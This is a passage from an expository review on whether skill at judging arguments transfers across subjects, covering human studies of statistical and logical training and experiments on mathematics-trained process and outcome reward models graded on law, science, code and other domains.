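Statistical training can reduce other errors too. People who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda often rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Truong (2022) replicated an earlier finding that training with Venn diagrams, which show one group inside another, reduces this mistake on new problems. It did so even when the purpose of the training was hidden from the participants.

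### Why a course in logic may help less

Logic seems like the ideal preparation for judging arguments, since its rules apply to any subject. A common test of logical reasoning uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with an A has a 4 on its back. People are asked to turn over only the cards that could break the rule. These are the A, which might not have a 4 on its back, and the 7, which might have an A. Many people turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever letter is on its back.

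The problem becomes easier when the rule concerns permission. For example, an airport official must check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination, and each form shows the passenger's destination on one side and vaccinations on the other. It is fairly obvious that the official should turn over the forms of passengers who are entering and of those without the vaccination. Familiarity with airports is not the whole explanation. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reports an experiment in which people saw only an abstract rule, that one must satisfy condition P before taking action A. About 60% solved this version, compared with 20% for the original cards.

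*On the natural selection of reasoning theories* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1989) explains this by proposing that people have a set of rules for permissions. One rule is that if the condition is not met, the action is forbidden, which would lead people to check the unvaccinated passenger. These rules are more abstract than knowledge of airports but less abstract than logic, since they apply only when someone needs permission to do something.

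In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver compared ways of teaching people to solve card problems. A lesson on the logic of "if" helped when it included worked examples of these problems, but had little effect without them. A full university course in logic brought no real improvement. A short lesson about obligations helped even without examples of card problems, especially when people could read the rule as an obligation. The students on the logic course had presumably learned the rules, so the difficulty seems to be applying an abstract rule to a particular case. However, Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found that undergraduate logic courses did carry over to a range of verbal reasoning problems, so the card problem may be an unusually hard test of a logic course.

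To study the effect of longer training, Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12%. The strongest objection among the answer choices was that crime in the two nearest comparable cities had fallen by 18%. Students who chose it had recognised the need for a control group, although the question didn't mention experiments.

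Psychology and medical students improved substantially on such questions and on statistical ones, while law and chemistry students did not. On problems like the airport one, law, medical and psychology students improved, and chemistry students again did not. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to what students practise in each field. Doctors and psychologists deal with uncertain evidence and with causes that are hard to separate, and lawyers deal with permissions and obligations. Chemistry students meet little of either in their first two years.

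The evidence is stronger for statistics than for logic. At Michigan, students' improvement on the airport-type problems differed so little between fields that the differences could be due to chance. Only 18 chemistry students took the second test, after nearly half the original group had left the programme. A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year and third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, first-years averaged 40.5% on statistics and research methods and third-years averaged 64.2%. For chemists, the averages were 29.0% and 33.8%. There were only 17 students in the more biological and experimental branches of psychology, and the third-years among them scored lower than the first-years.

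Chemistry is as rigorous as psychology, so training in a rigorous subject does not by itself make people better at judging every kind of argument. A judge trained on mathematics has mostly seen arguments in which each step either follows or doesn't. It may have had no practice checking whether another cause could explain a fall in crime, and nothing in the graduate studies suggests that it would learn to do this from algebra.

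### Remembering an analogy and recognising a good one

Judging might still transfer further than solving. Gick and Holyoak's participants failed mainly because they did not think of the relevant story. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested whether people who fail to recall a good analogy can recognise one.

Participants read 32 short stories. In one, a hawk called Karla escapes a hunter's badly made arrows, realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some. The grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, participants read new stories and wrote down any old story that came to mind. Other people saw the old and new stories side by side and rated how sound each match was, meaning how well they could predict what happens in one story from the other. The table gives averages over 20 sets of stories, with the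 versions of the hawk story as examples.

| New story | What it shares with the old one | Soundness, from 1 to 5 | Recalled the old story |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle gives a hunter feathers, and he stops attacking | Characters and plot | 4.41 | 56% |
| A country sells computers to an enemy, which stops attacking | Plot only | 4.16 | 12% |
| An eagle gives a hunter feathers, and he shoots her with them | Characters only | 2.70 | 53% |
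| A country sells computers to an enemy, which attacks using them | Neither | 2.58 | 9% |

People remembered stories almost entirely by their characters, but rated soundness almost entirely by plot, meaning what caused what. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same people did both tasks, with broadly similar results, so they often considered the stories that came to mind poor matches. People still remembered the plots, since those who had to choose between possible matches in a later experiment could tell them apart by plot.

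A judge is more like the people rating soundness, because the argument is already in front of it. It only has to check whether the converging rays would work, not think of them. If transfer usually fails because of poor recall, a change of subject should hurt judging less than solving.

This inference has limits. The people rating soundness had both stories to compare, whereas a judge usually sees one solution and has to supply the standard itself, for example by remembering that a fall in crime needs a comparison with other cities. Sometimes a judge also has to invent a counterexample. To see that the second cigarette argument is invalid, a reader has to imagine a world where its premises are true and its conclusion false, and nothing in the argument suggests one.

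The stories also required no expertise. Gentner and colleagues mention a study by Reed in which people rated how useful one mathematics problem would be for solving another. They sometimes rated a problem that looked similar but had a different solution above one that looked different but had the same solution. In related work by Novick, expert mathematicians were quicker than novices to reject a misleading resemblance. People may therefore be able to judge by structure only in subjects where they know enough to see it. The belief bias experiments also suggest this, since people could see the whole argument and still judged it largely by its conclusion. None of these researchers ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train people to judge arguments in one field and then compare how far judging and solving carry over to another.

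### The dispute over critical thinking

Philosophers of education have long disagreed about whether a general ability to judge arguments could exist. In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), John McPeck argued that thinking is always about something, so a general skill of critical thinking makes no more sense than a skill of thinking about nothing in particular. He also held that each field has its own standards for what counts as a good reason. On his view, the hard part of assessing a real argument is usually understanding its claims and knowing whether they are true, which requires knowledge of the subject.

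Harvey Siegel replied that the first argument proves too much, because cycling is a general skill even though nobody can ride a bicycle without riding a particular one. Robert Ennis pointed out that the debate involved several claims. One can accept that critical thinking requires background knowledge, and that standards of proof differ between fields, and still think that some principles hold in all of them. For example, a circular argument is as bad in history as in physics. Ennis also accepted that students seldom apply such principles in a new field unless somebody teaches them to, so transfer has to be studied by experiment.

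The results on the law of large numbers count against the strongest version of McPeck's view, since people learned one principle and used it on slot machines and on the choice of a college. But using it well does take knowledge of the subject. A diner learns little about a restaurant from one meal, while one careful measurement of a metal's melting point may be enough, and someone who knows only the law can't tell which case is which. This suggests that a judge could carry over some checks from mathematics, such as looking for contradictions or for steps that assume the conclusion. The judge would still need to know genetics to decide whether a particular step in a genetics argument is acceptable.

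Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled experiments on teaching critical thinking in two large reviews. The 2008 review covered 117 studies with more than 20,000 participants, and the average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. In the 2015 review, the average effect was 0.30 on standardised general tests, which mostly involve assessing short arguments on everyday topics. That is four or five points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Gains were larger on tests of critical thinking within a particular subject.

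So teaching does improve scores on both kinds of test, which is more than the reviews of memory training found for far transfer. But neither figure measures transfer between subjects. A student who takes a course on assessing arguments and then a general test of that skill has practised something close to the test, and a nursing student who improves on a test of reasoning about nursing has shown improvement only in nursing. To measure the transfer that matters for judges, researchers would have to teach critical thinking in one subject, such as nursing, and test it in another, such as economics.

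The 2008 review is more informative about how to teach. Courses that taught general principles and also applied them within a subject had the largest average effect, 0.94, while courses that immersed students in a subject without stating any principles had the smallest, 0.09. The differences were much smaller in the 2015 review, so these figures probably exaggerate the benefit of teaching principles explicitly. If explicit principles do help, the usual training of an outcome reward model resembles immersion, because it doesn't state what makes an argument good. A generative judge that learns from written checks is at least trained on the reasons for a verdict, but those reasons may apply only to mathematics.

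## What happens when a judge trained on mathematics grades other subjects?

Research on people lacks an experiment in which someone learns to judge arguments in one field and then judges them in another. This experiment is straightforward to run on a language model, and most researchers who have done so started by training the model on mathematics. For a judge trained this way, the smallest change from its training material is to harder mathematics.

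### From school problems to olympiad problems

People can mark solutions to easy problems more cheaply and reliably than solutions to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) therefore trained judges only on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. Hard problems can't be scored by comparing final answers with a key unless someone already knows the answers.

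Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, report how much a judge's performance drops as problems get harder. They used ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A judge has to identify that step or report that there isn't one. The table shows two process reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. One was trained on PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected on competition problems, and the other on Math-Shepherd, a set of automatic labels on grade-school and competition problems.

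| Source of the problems | PRM800K judge: errors found | PRM800K judge: correct solutions accepted | Math-Shepherd judge: errors found | Math-Shepherd judge: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 53% | 95% | 52% | 97% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 48% | 90% | 20% | 97% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 36% | 87% | 7% | 96% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 30% | 86% | 4% | 97% |

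Both judges kept accepting most correct solutions but missed more and more of the errors. The Math-Shepherd judge is nearly useless on olympiad problems, and it was already poor on competition problems of the kind it had trained on. The labels it was trained on are probably part of the reason. To label a step, the Math-Shepherd method cuts the solution off after that step and has a model finish it several times. If the model reaches the right answer, the step counts as good, even if it contains a mistake that the model later corrected.

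These falls don't measure transfer alone, because olympiad errors may be harder for any judge to find, even one trained on olympiad problems. But familiarity seems to matter too. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained on PRM800K scored 55.3 on MATH and only 34.0 on the easier GSM8K. (The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table, which is low if either rate is low.) PRM800K contains some of MATH's test problems, which may have inflated the MATH score.

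*MASPRM* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, with judges trained on the target problems, and finds partial transfer between two sets of mathematics problems. It took judges trained on either GSM8K or MATH and used them on the other set to guide a small model's search for solutions. These judges did 3.9 to 9.3 percentage points worse than judges trained on the target set, but 5.4 to 11.1 points better than ranking solutions by the probability the small model assigned them.

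In *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a judge with two million parameters takes as input the internal activations of the model that wrote the solution, instead of the solution's text. After training on GSM8K alone, it did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as a 7-billion-parameter judge. Li and Zhu take this as evidence that it had learned reusable features of good reasoning. However, both judges often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one among the eight candidates. Even when trained on OlympiadBench itself, the small judge beat the best simple rule, such as choosing the most probable solution or the one with the fewest steps, by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. This comparison favours the rules, because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each model after seeing the results, but a judge can evidently do about this well without following an argument.

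### Fourteen subjects

Early tests outside mathematics were encouraging. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tried their judges on recent physics and chemistry exam questions, and the process reward model still beat majority voting. In the same year, researchers trained a small classifier to find mistakes using BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of reasoning errors in tasks such as sorting words. On tasks it had never seen, the classifier generally did better than a larger model that was only prompted. Both tests stayed fairly close to mathematics, though, since physics and chemistry exams are full of calculation and the BIG-Bench tasks are short puzzles with definite rules.

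*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went much further, testing judges on about 150 questions in each of 14 subjects. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a college-level collection with ten answer choices per question. (*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) counts 145 for law and 130 for biology.) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the solutions, and the main comparison uses 16 per question. Each judge scored every step, and a solution's lowest step score became the weight of its vote.

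The table shows how many percentage points this weighting added to plain majority voting. "Qwen" is Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, apparently the same PRM800K judge as in the previous table. The Math-Shepherd judge was trained on the automatic labels of the same name, here with a different backbone. Zeng and colleagues trained the VersaPRM judge on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Plain majority vote | Qwen | Math-Shepherd | VersaPRM |
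|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +1.73 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +3.34 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.46 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34% | +1.68 | +0.87 | +3.16 |
| Engineering | 51.67% | +1.46 | −0.60 | +3.60 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | +0.67 | −0.13 | +2.93 |
| Other | 55.53% | +0.54 | −0.06 | +3.47 |
| Economics | 62.00% | +0.53 | +0.33 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +1.31 | +7.93 |
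| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | −0.13 | +4.30 |
| Computer science | 55.80% | +0.33 | +0.27 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | 0.00 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +0.57 | +2.14 |

Judges trained on mathematics tend to improve more in subjects that involve more calculation. Suppose a physics solution calculates the energy of a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second as ½ × 2 × 3² = 18. A judge can see that the answer should be 9 without knowing any physics. A law solution, however, might argue that a spoken promise to sell a bicycle binds nobody because every contract has to be in writing. The conclusion follows from the premise, but a judge must know some law to see that the premise is false. Business probably ranks high because many of its questions are about interest and prices. Computer science is an exception, because the judges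 barely improved there even though Zeng and colleagues count it as close to mathematics.

Pisano and Navigli found a similar pattern with a different measure. On MR-Ben, a test in which judges look for the first wrong step in solutions from several subjects, the PRM800K judge had an F1 score of 47.7 in mathematics, 33.2 in chemistry, 28.7 in physics, 18.8 in medicine, 17.7 in biology and 8.8 in logic. A stronger judge, trained on a large private set of mathematics solutions, scored 55.5 in mathematics and 19.0 in logic, again its worst subject. A third judge, Skywork-PRM-7B, was an exception and did better in biology and chemistry than in mathematics.

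The scores for logic are evidence against the idea that these judges learned to check validity in general. Logic problems need little outside knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the scores as it can in medicine. Transfer from formal reasoning to mathematics also looks weak. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training a judge on 20,000 artificial examples of symbolic reasoning raised its average F1 score on the mathematics problems of ProcessBench from 4.1 to only 19.2.

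### Could something other than the subject explain the gap?

A judge can only choose among the solutions it gets. If the 16 solutions to a law question never include the right answer, or nearly all of them already agree on it, even a perfect judge adds nothing. Gains could therefore shrink from one subject to another even if the judge's skill transferred fully. But voting with VersaPRM on the same law solutions gained 7.93 points, so a better judge could improve the results there. The Qwen judge achieved about three quarters of VersaPRM's gain in mathematics, half in physics, a quarter in chemistry and a twentieth in law. History is less clear because VersaPRM also gained little there.

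The same comparison, repeated with stronger models, largely addresses the concern that an 8-billion-parameter model writes law solutions too poor for any judge to sort. Zeng and colleagues saw similar trends when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions. On law questions they also tried DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model trained to reason at length, and VersaPRM still did slightly better than both the plain vote and the Qwen judge.

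Which model wrote the solutions can matter in other ways, however. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues tested seven language models in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* and found that process reward models helped ordinary mathematics models but not reasoning models, whose results they sometimes made worse. So judges can fail to transfer even when the subject stays the same.

The multiple-choice format can't explain the gradient either, since the mathematics questions had it too. But it does make the results harder to interpret, because a solution can reach the right letter by elimination or luck. If a judge marks down that solution for its bad argument, the right answer loses a vote. Such solutions are common outside mathematics. In *ReTraceQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning, small language models gave a correct answer with flawed reasoning in 14% to 24% of cases.

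Weighted voting might also hide some transfer. If a judge scores nearly every philosophy solution around 0.9, the votes have almost equal weight and the result will be close to the plain vote, even if the judge ranks the solutions correctly. But with best-of-N, where only the ranking matters, the mathematics-trained judges did not beat the plain vote in any group of subjects outside mathematics, whereas VersaPRM did.

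Sampling error is a more serious problem. A gain of 0.34 points on 150 questions is half a question, so the figures must be averages over several draws of solutions. Suppose weighting changes the outcome on ten of the 150 questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. The net result would typically be about three questions either way, or two percentage points. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, and by this rough standard even the gain of 2.94 points in physics is not very secure. Nor can the results reliably rank law, philosophy and history.

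Pooled results are more reliable. Zeng and colleagues grouped nine subjects far from mathematics, with about 1,300 questions in total. The Qwen judge gained 0.40 points on this group, or about five questions, while VersaPRM gained 3.31 points, or about 43 questions. All five mathematics-trained judges in the study gained between 1.67 and 4.80 points in mathematics, but only between 0.10 and 0.86 in the distant group. The judges voted on the same solutions, so their results are not independent, but the overall drop in gains away from mathematics is unlikely to be an accident.

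### From mathematics to code

The most favourable result for transfer comes from programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code. Both started from Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times the size of the base models in the VersaPRM study. Each judge then picked the best of eight programs, or the best of four when the slower reasoning model QwQ wrote them. The table gives the share of problems solved on four programming tests.

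| Model that wrote the programs | Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Majority vote | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| | Mathematics judge | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| | Code judge | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Majority vote | 85.8% | 77.6% | 28.2% | 59.4% |
| | Mathematics judge | 91.5% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% |
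| | Code judge | 89.0% | 78.4% | 29.7% | 60.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Majority vote | 86.8% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 54.6% |
| | Mathematics judge | 89.6% | 76.2% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| | Code judge | 86.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

The mathematics judge did better than the code judge in eight of the 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges generalise robustly from mathematics to code. This would fit the gradient, because a program, like a calculation, consists of steps with exact meanings.

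Surprisingly, training on mathematics prepared the judge to grade code better than training on code did. One explanation is that the code training was worse, because a language model labelled the code solutions, whereas humans labelled part of the mathematics data (PRM800K). The other is that the backbone could already recognise a good program, and either kind of data only trained it to express this as a score. The study has no untrained copy of the backbone as a control, so we can't tell how much of the result is transfer.

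Chen and colleagues also measured how similarly the mathematics and code solutions preferred by the mathematics judge activate a language model's weights. The preferred solutions in the two fields resembled each other more than unselected ones did (30.95 against 26.75), and solutions that included rethinking tended to get higher scores. The judge's scores therefore seem to reflect something common to both fields, but this could be a habit of careful writers rather than sound reasoning.

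### What training on more subjects changed

To make VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues collected 5,750 further MMLU-Pro questions and had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 16 solutions to each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then looked for the first bad step in each of the 84,098 usable solutions. The team used the resulting labels to continue training a judge already trained on PRM800K.

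With this extra training, the judge's gain over the plain vote in law rose from 0.97 points to 7.93, and its average gain outside mathematics rose from 1.10 to 3.68. Its gain in mathematics rose by more than that average, from 3.00 to 6.47, although it had already trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematical steps. The new solutions came from the same model as the test solutions and had the same format, and adapting to that model and format probably accounts for some of the improvement in every subject.

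Zeng and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the format and the model's style could explain all of the judge's improvement. They trained one copy of the judge on only the mathematics questions from the new data, and another on the same amount of the new data drawn at random from all subjects. Both copies saw the format and style equally often. The copy trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics too, so the variety of subjects itself helped.

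Another of their comparisons is evidence against general transfer from mathematics. They trained a version of VersaPRM directly from the ordinary Llama model, without the earlier training on PRM800K. It did worse in mathematics but about equally well in other subjects. If the earlier training had taught the judge to recognise sound reasoning in general, we would expect it to help in those subjects too, unless the new data taught the same skill so thoroughly that the earlier training no longer mattered.

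Every subject in VersaPRM's test was also in its training data, so these results don't show whether it learned to judge reasoning in general or learned 14 subjects separately. To find out, someone would have to train it on 13 subjects and test it on the one left out, such as law. *ContextPRM* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It applied stricter labels to VersaPRM's training solutions and showed the judge only the question, the current step and the one before it. In the nine subjects far from mathematics, the resulting judge gained 6.5 points over the plain vote, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM in the same test. A version trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM, which suggests that a judge doesn't need practice in every subject it will grade. In mathematics, however, the full judge scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

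The labels are another weak point. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the solutions labelled correct and 70% of those labelled flawed. *ContextPRM* applied a stricter standard and found an error in a quarter of the solutions labelled correct in VersaPRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a judge on part of the same collection and tested it on the rest. The judge found the first error in 77% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 36% of the correct ones. Noisy labels may partly explain this result, because a judge can't learn a consistent standard from them.

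Even this quality depended on giving the labelling model the right answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. When Zeng and colleagues took both away, the model's agreement with them fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions it had previously called correct, and from 70% to 62% on the others. The first group contained only 30 solutions, but the fall is far too large to be chance. The model must have rejected nearly all the solutions that the researchers considered sound. Because they removed the answer and the definitions together, we can't tell which mattered more. If it was mostly the answer, this way of training a judge for law or biology works only on questions with known answers.

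## Which kinds of judge and which training data carry over furthest?

VersaPRM improved when Zeng and colleagues trained it on more subjects, but it is only one kind of judge, a discriminative process reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, by Dong Bok Lee and colleagues, compared this kind with three others under the same conditions. The four judges' ranking in mathematics poorly predicted their ranking in other domains.

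### Four kinds of judge under one protocol

Lee and colleagues trained outcome and process judges, each in a discriminative and a generative version, and used the same backbone for all four in each comparison. The discriminative judges learned directly from the marks. For the generative judges, a larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote checks of the training solutions, and the team kept only those that agreed with the known marks. The test was much stricter for the process judge, whose checks had to be right about every step up to the first mistake, than for the outcome judge, whose checks only had to give the right verdict on the whole solution.

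In mathematics, the judges were trained on PRM800K and then chose one of 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. Among the discriminative judges, the process judge beat the outcome judge, as Lightman and colleagues had found in 2023. The discriminative outcome judge did worse than a majority vote when it had a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Both generative judges beat both discriminative ones, and the generative outcome judge did slightly better than the generative process judge.

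For the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues used VersaPRM's training solutions and test questions, with a 14-billion-parameter backbone. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when each judge chose the best of 16 solutions.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome judge | Discriminative process judge | Generative outcome judge | Generative process judge |
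|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The generative outcome judge did best whichever model wrote the solutions, and it did not do notably worse than the others in any subject. Marks on individual steps no longer gave the discriminative judge an advantage. The generative process judge came last in three rows but second in the other two, so the paper's description of it as "not competitive" is a little harsh. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the discriminative judges hardly improved on the vote. Two other backbones, each with 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

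Subject matter may not be the only reason the ranking changed. PRM800K has human marks for every step, so in the mathematics experiments the outcome judges learned whether a solution was free of errors. In the experiments on 14 subjects, they learned whether the final answer was right, which is also what the test counts. This closer match between training and test might have raised the outcome judges' ranking even if every question had still been about mathematics.

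The generative outcome judge also uses far more computation than a discriminative judge. It writes ten checks of each solution and averages the results, which takes 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 for the discriminative judge. Some of its lead may come from this extra computation rather than from what it learned in training.

Lee and colleagues then tested the same judges, without further training, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), medical exam questions (MedQA) and law exams (LEXam). The generative outcome judge did best on the science questions. In medicine and law, both generative judges did much better than the discriminative ones. Because the judges had already trained on science, health and law, these tests show that the advantage holds for questions from new sources, but leave open whether it holds in unfamiliar subjects.

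### One subject or fourteen?

Lee and colleagues also trained each kind of judge on a single subject and tested it on that subject. Both discriminative judges did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the outcome judge's performance fell slightly more. The generative judges did only slightly worse, and in some subjects they did better.

The experiment suggests, if anything, that discriminative judges transfer better than generative ones. If a law judge gets much worse when trained without physics and history solutions, it had been learning something useful from them. The discriminative judges therefore gained more from other subjects. The generative judges had less to gain because they could do well after training on a few hundred questions in one subject.

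A plausible reason is that a discriminative judge has to learn to turn the backbone's internal activity into a score, which pretraining doesn't teach, so marks from any subject help. A generative judge writes text, which its backbone can already do, and the text can draw on whatever the backbone knows. For example, one law question in the training data is about a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The solution given is that the shopper had no duty to act. In its check of that solution, QwQ-32B wrote that Good Samaritan laws usually protect people who help but don't oblige anyone to help, and that common law traditionally imposes no duty to rescue. These legal rules aren't in the question, and a judge wouldn't learn them from checking algebra.

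The comparison changes the amount of training data as well as its variety. The full set has 5,750 questions, but the law-only judge was trained on 500 and the history-only judge on 81. Some of the discriminative judges' drop in performance must come from training on less data. For VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues held the amount fixed and found that variety still helped, but there is no such control for the other three kinds of judge.

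Anyone with only a few marked solutions in a new subject should therefore probably start with a generative judge. This advice rests more on what the backbone model can already do in that subject than on what the judge learned in an old one.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Training for process judges usually stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain at least one wrong step but end in the right answer. Process judges did particularly badly on these. When the backbone grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 7 billion, outcome judges got better at accepting such solutions and process judges got worse, perhaps because the larger process judges had learned more thoroughly to treat everything after a mistake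 as wrong.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the judge is for. If someone only wants the right answer, the judge is wrong to reject a solution that reaches it. Someone who wants a sound argument would accept a solution that retracts its mistake, but not one whose mistakes cancel out. The test counts both kinds of solution as acceptable, so it can't show whether the outcome judges tell them apart.

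An outcome judge could also accept all these solutions just by recognising the final answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome judges did much worse, which suggests they weren't relying only on the answer. The drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

The outcome judges must therefore be using the intermediate steps, but the test doesn't show how. A judge could detect that the steps don't belong together, or that they don't mention the quantities in the last line, without checking whether any step is correct. Changing one number in an otherwise intact argument would be a more informative test.

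### How small errors add up

A process judge has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. Suppose it passes a sound step 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, and accepts a solution only if every step passes. It then accepts a sound 10-step solution 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, but a sound 50-step solution only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To accept the 50-step solution as often as the 10-step one, it would have to pass 99.6% of sound steps.

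A similar problem affects rankings. Suppose a judge gives 0.98 to every step in which it sees no fault, and multiplies the scores. A sound 50-step solution gets 0.36, while a 5-step solution containing a mistake that the judge missed gets 0.90. Best-of-N would then select the wrong solution because it is shorter. Assuming that the judge's errors are independent may overstate the problem. If the judge tends to reject sound steps in clusters, because it has misunderstood one part of the argument, fewer solutions will be affected.

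Lee and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for some dependence between steps. Let u₁ be the probability that the first step is right, u₂ the probability that the second is right given that the first is, and so on up to the last step, T. The probability that the whole solution is right is the product of all these. A process judge estimates each one, and δₜ is the error in the logarithm of its estimate for step t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error for the whole solution is Δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T. The theorem is that the expected value of Δ² is at least

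(σ² − 2kρ) × T.

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the errors across steps. We assume that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated. Closer errors can partly cancel, but we assume that the covariance of any two is at least −ρ. We also assume that σ² is greater than 2kρ, since otherwise the bound would be zero or negative, and so uninformative. The bound follows because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances, which is at least σ²T, plus twice the sum of the pairwise covariances. At most kT pairs of steps are within k steps of each other, so cancellation can remove at most 2kρT.

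For example, suppose the estimates are typically off by about 10% per step and the errors are independent, so that σ² is about 0.01 and ρ is zero. The typical error in the judge's overall probability is then at least a factor of 1.4 for a 10-step solution and at least a factor of 2 for a 50-step solution. A generative process judge's written checks also vary from one sample to the next, which adds a further term to σ² in the bound.

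Lee and colleagues show that an outcome judge's expected squared error stays below a constant however long the solution is. But they assume that the variance of the error doesn't grow with length, which is already most of the conclusion. A judge that reads 50 steps at once could easily be less accurate than one that reads five, and only experiments can show whether it is.

The theorem also assumes that if a solution ends correctly, every earlier step was correct, which is false for solutions that recover from a mistake. It applies to judges that multiply their step scores, while the judges in the experiments used the lowest step score. This difference in scoring probably matters little, since the two methods gave almost identical results on the 14 subjects.

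The experiments support part of the theory. As solutions got longer, the process judges' verdicts got considerably worse compared with those of the outcome judges. Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges improved less on the majority vote in subjects with longer solutions. The correlation between length and improvement was −0.61 for the generative process judge and −0.06 for the discriminative one, while for the outcome judges it was positive, at 0.32 and 0.40. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant, so only the −0.61 is. Length therefore doesn't explain differences between subjects for discriminative process judges such as VersaPRM.

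### Noisy labels and discarded checks

Label noise is a more likely explanation for the discriminative process judges' results, since the automatic step marks in the 14 subjects contain many mistakes. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human marks in PRM800K, the discriminative process judge got much worse at mathematics, while the generative process judge was less affected.

The generative process judge had a different problem in the 14 subjects, because it was trained on shorter solutions than it was tested on. The filter kept a written check only if it agreed with the marks on every step. This is less likely for longer solutions, so the filter removed most of their checks. It kept 28% of the material overall and 13.5% in engineering, compared with 51% overall for the generative outcome judge. The process judge tended to improve least in subjects where this mismatch in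 length was largest, with a correlation of −0.63.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole gap. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the material and reduced the mismatch in length by about a third, but the generative process judge improved only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still five points behind the outcome judge. Replacing many of the step marks with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash helped the generative judge by about the same amount and raised the discriminative process judge from 65.6% to 66.6%. The new marks may have been noisy too, so noise could still have a larger effect than these gains suggest.

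Automatic step marks seem to add little. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compared two judges on finding the first error in solutions from the same 14 subjects. The judge trained on the mark for every step reached an F1 score of 49.5, and the one trained only on whether each solution contained an error reached 46.0.

However, judging a solution step by step is not always worse than judging only its outcome. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches by using models as generative judges of their own solutions. The models had learned to solve problems in one subject by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward.

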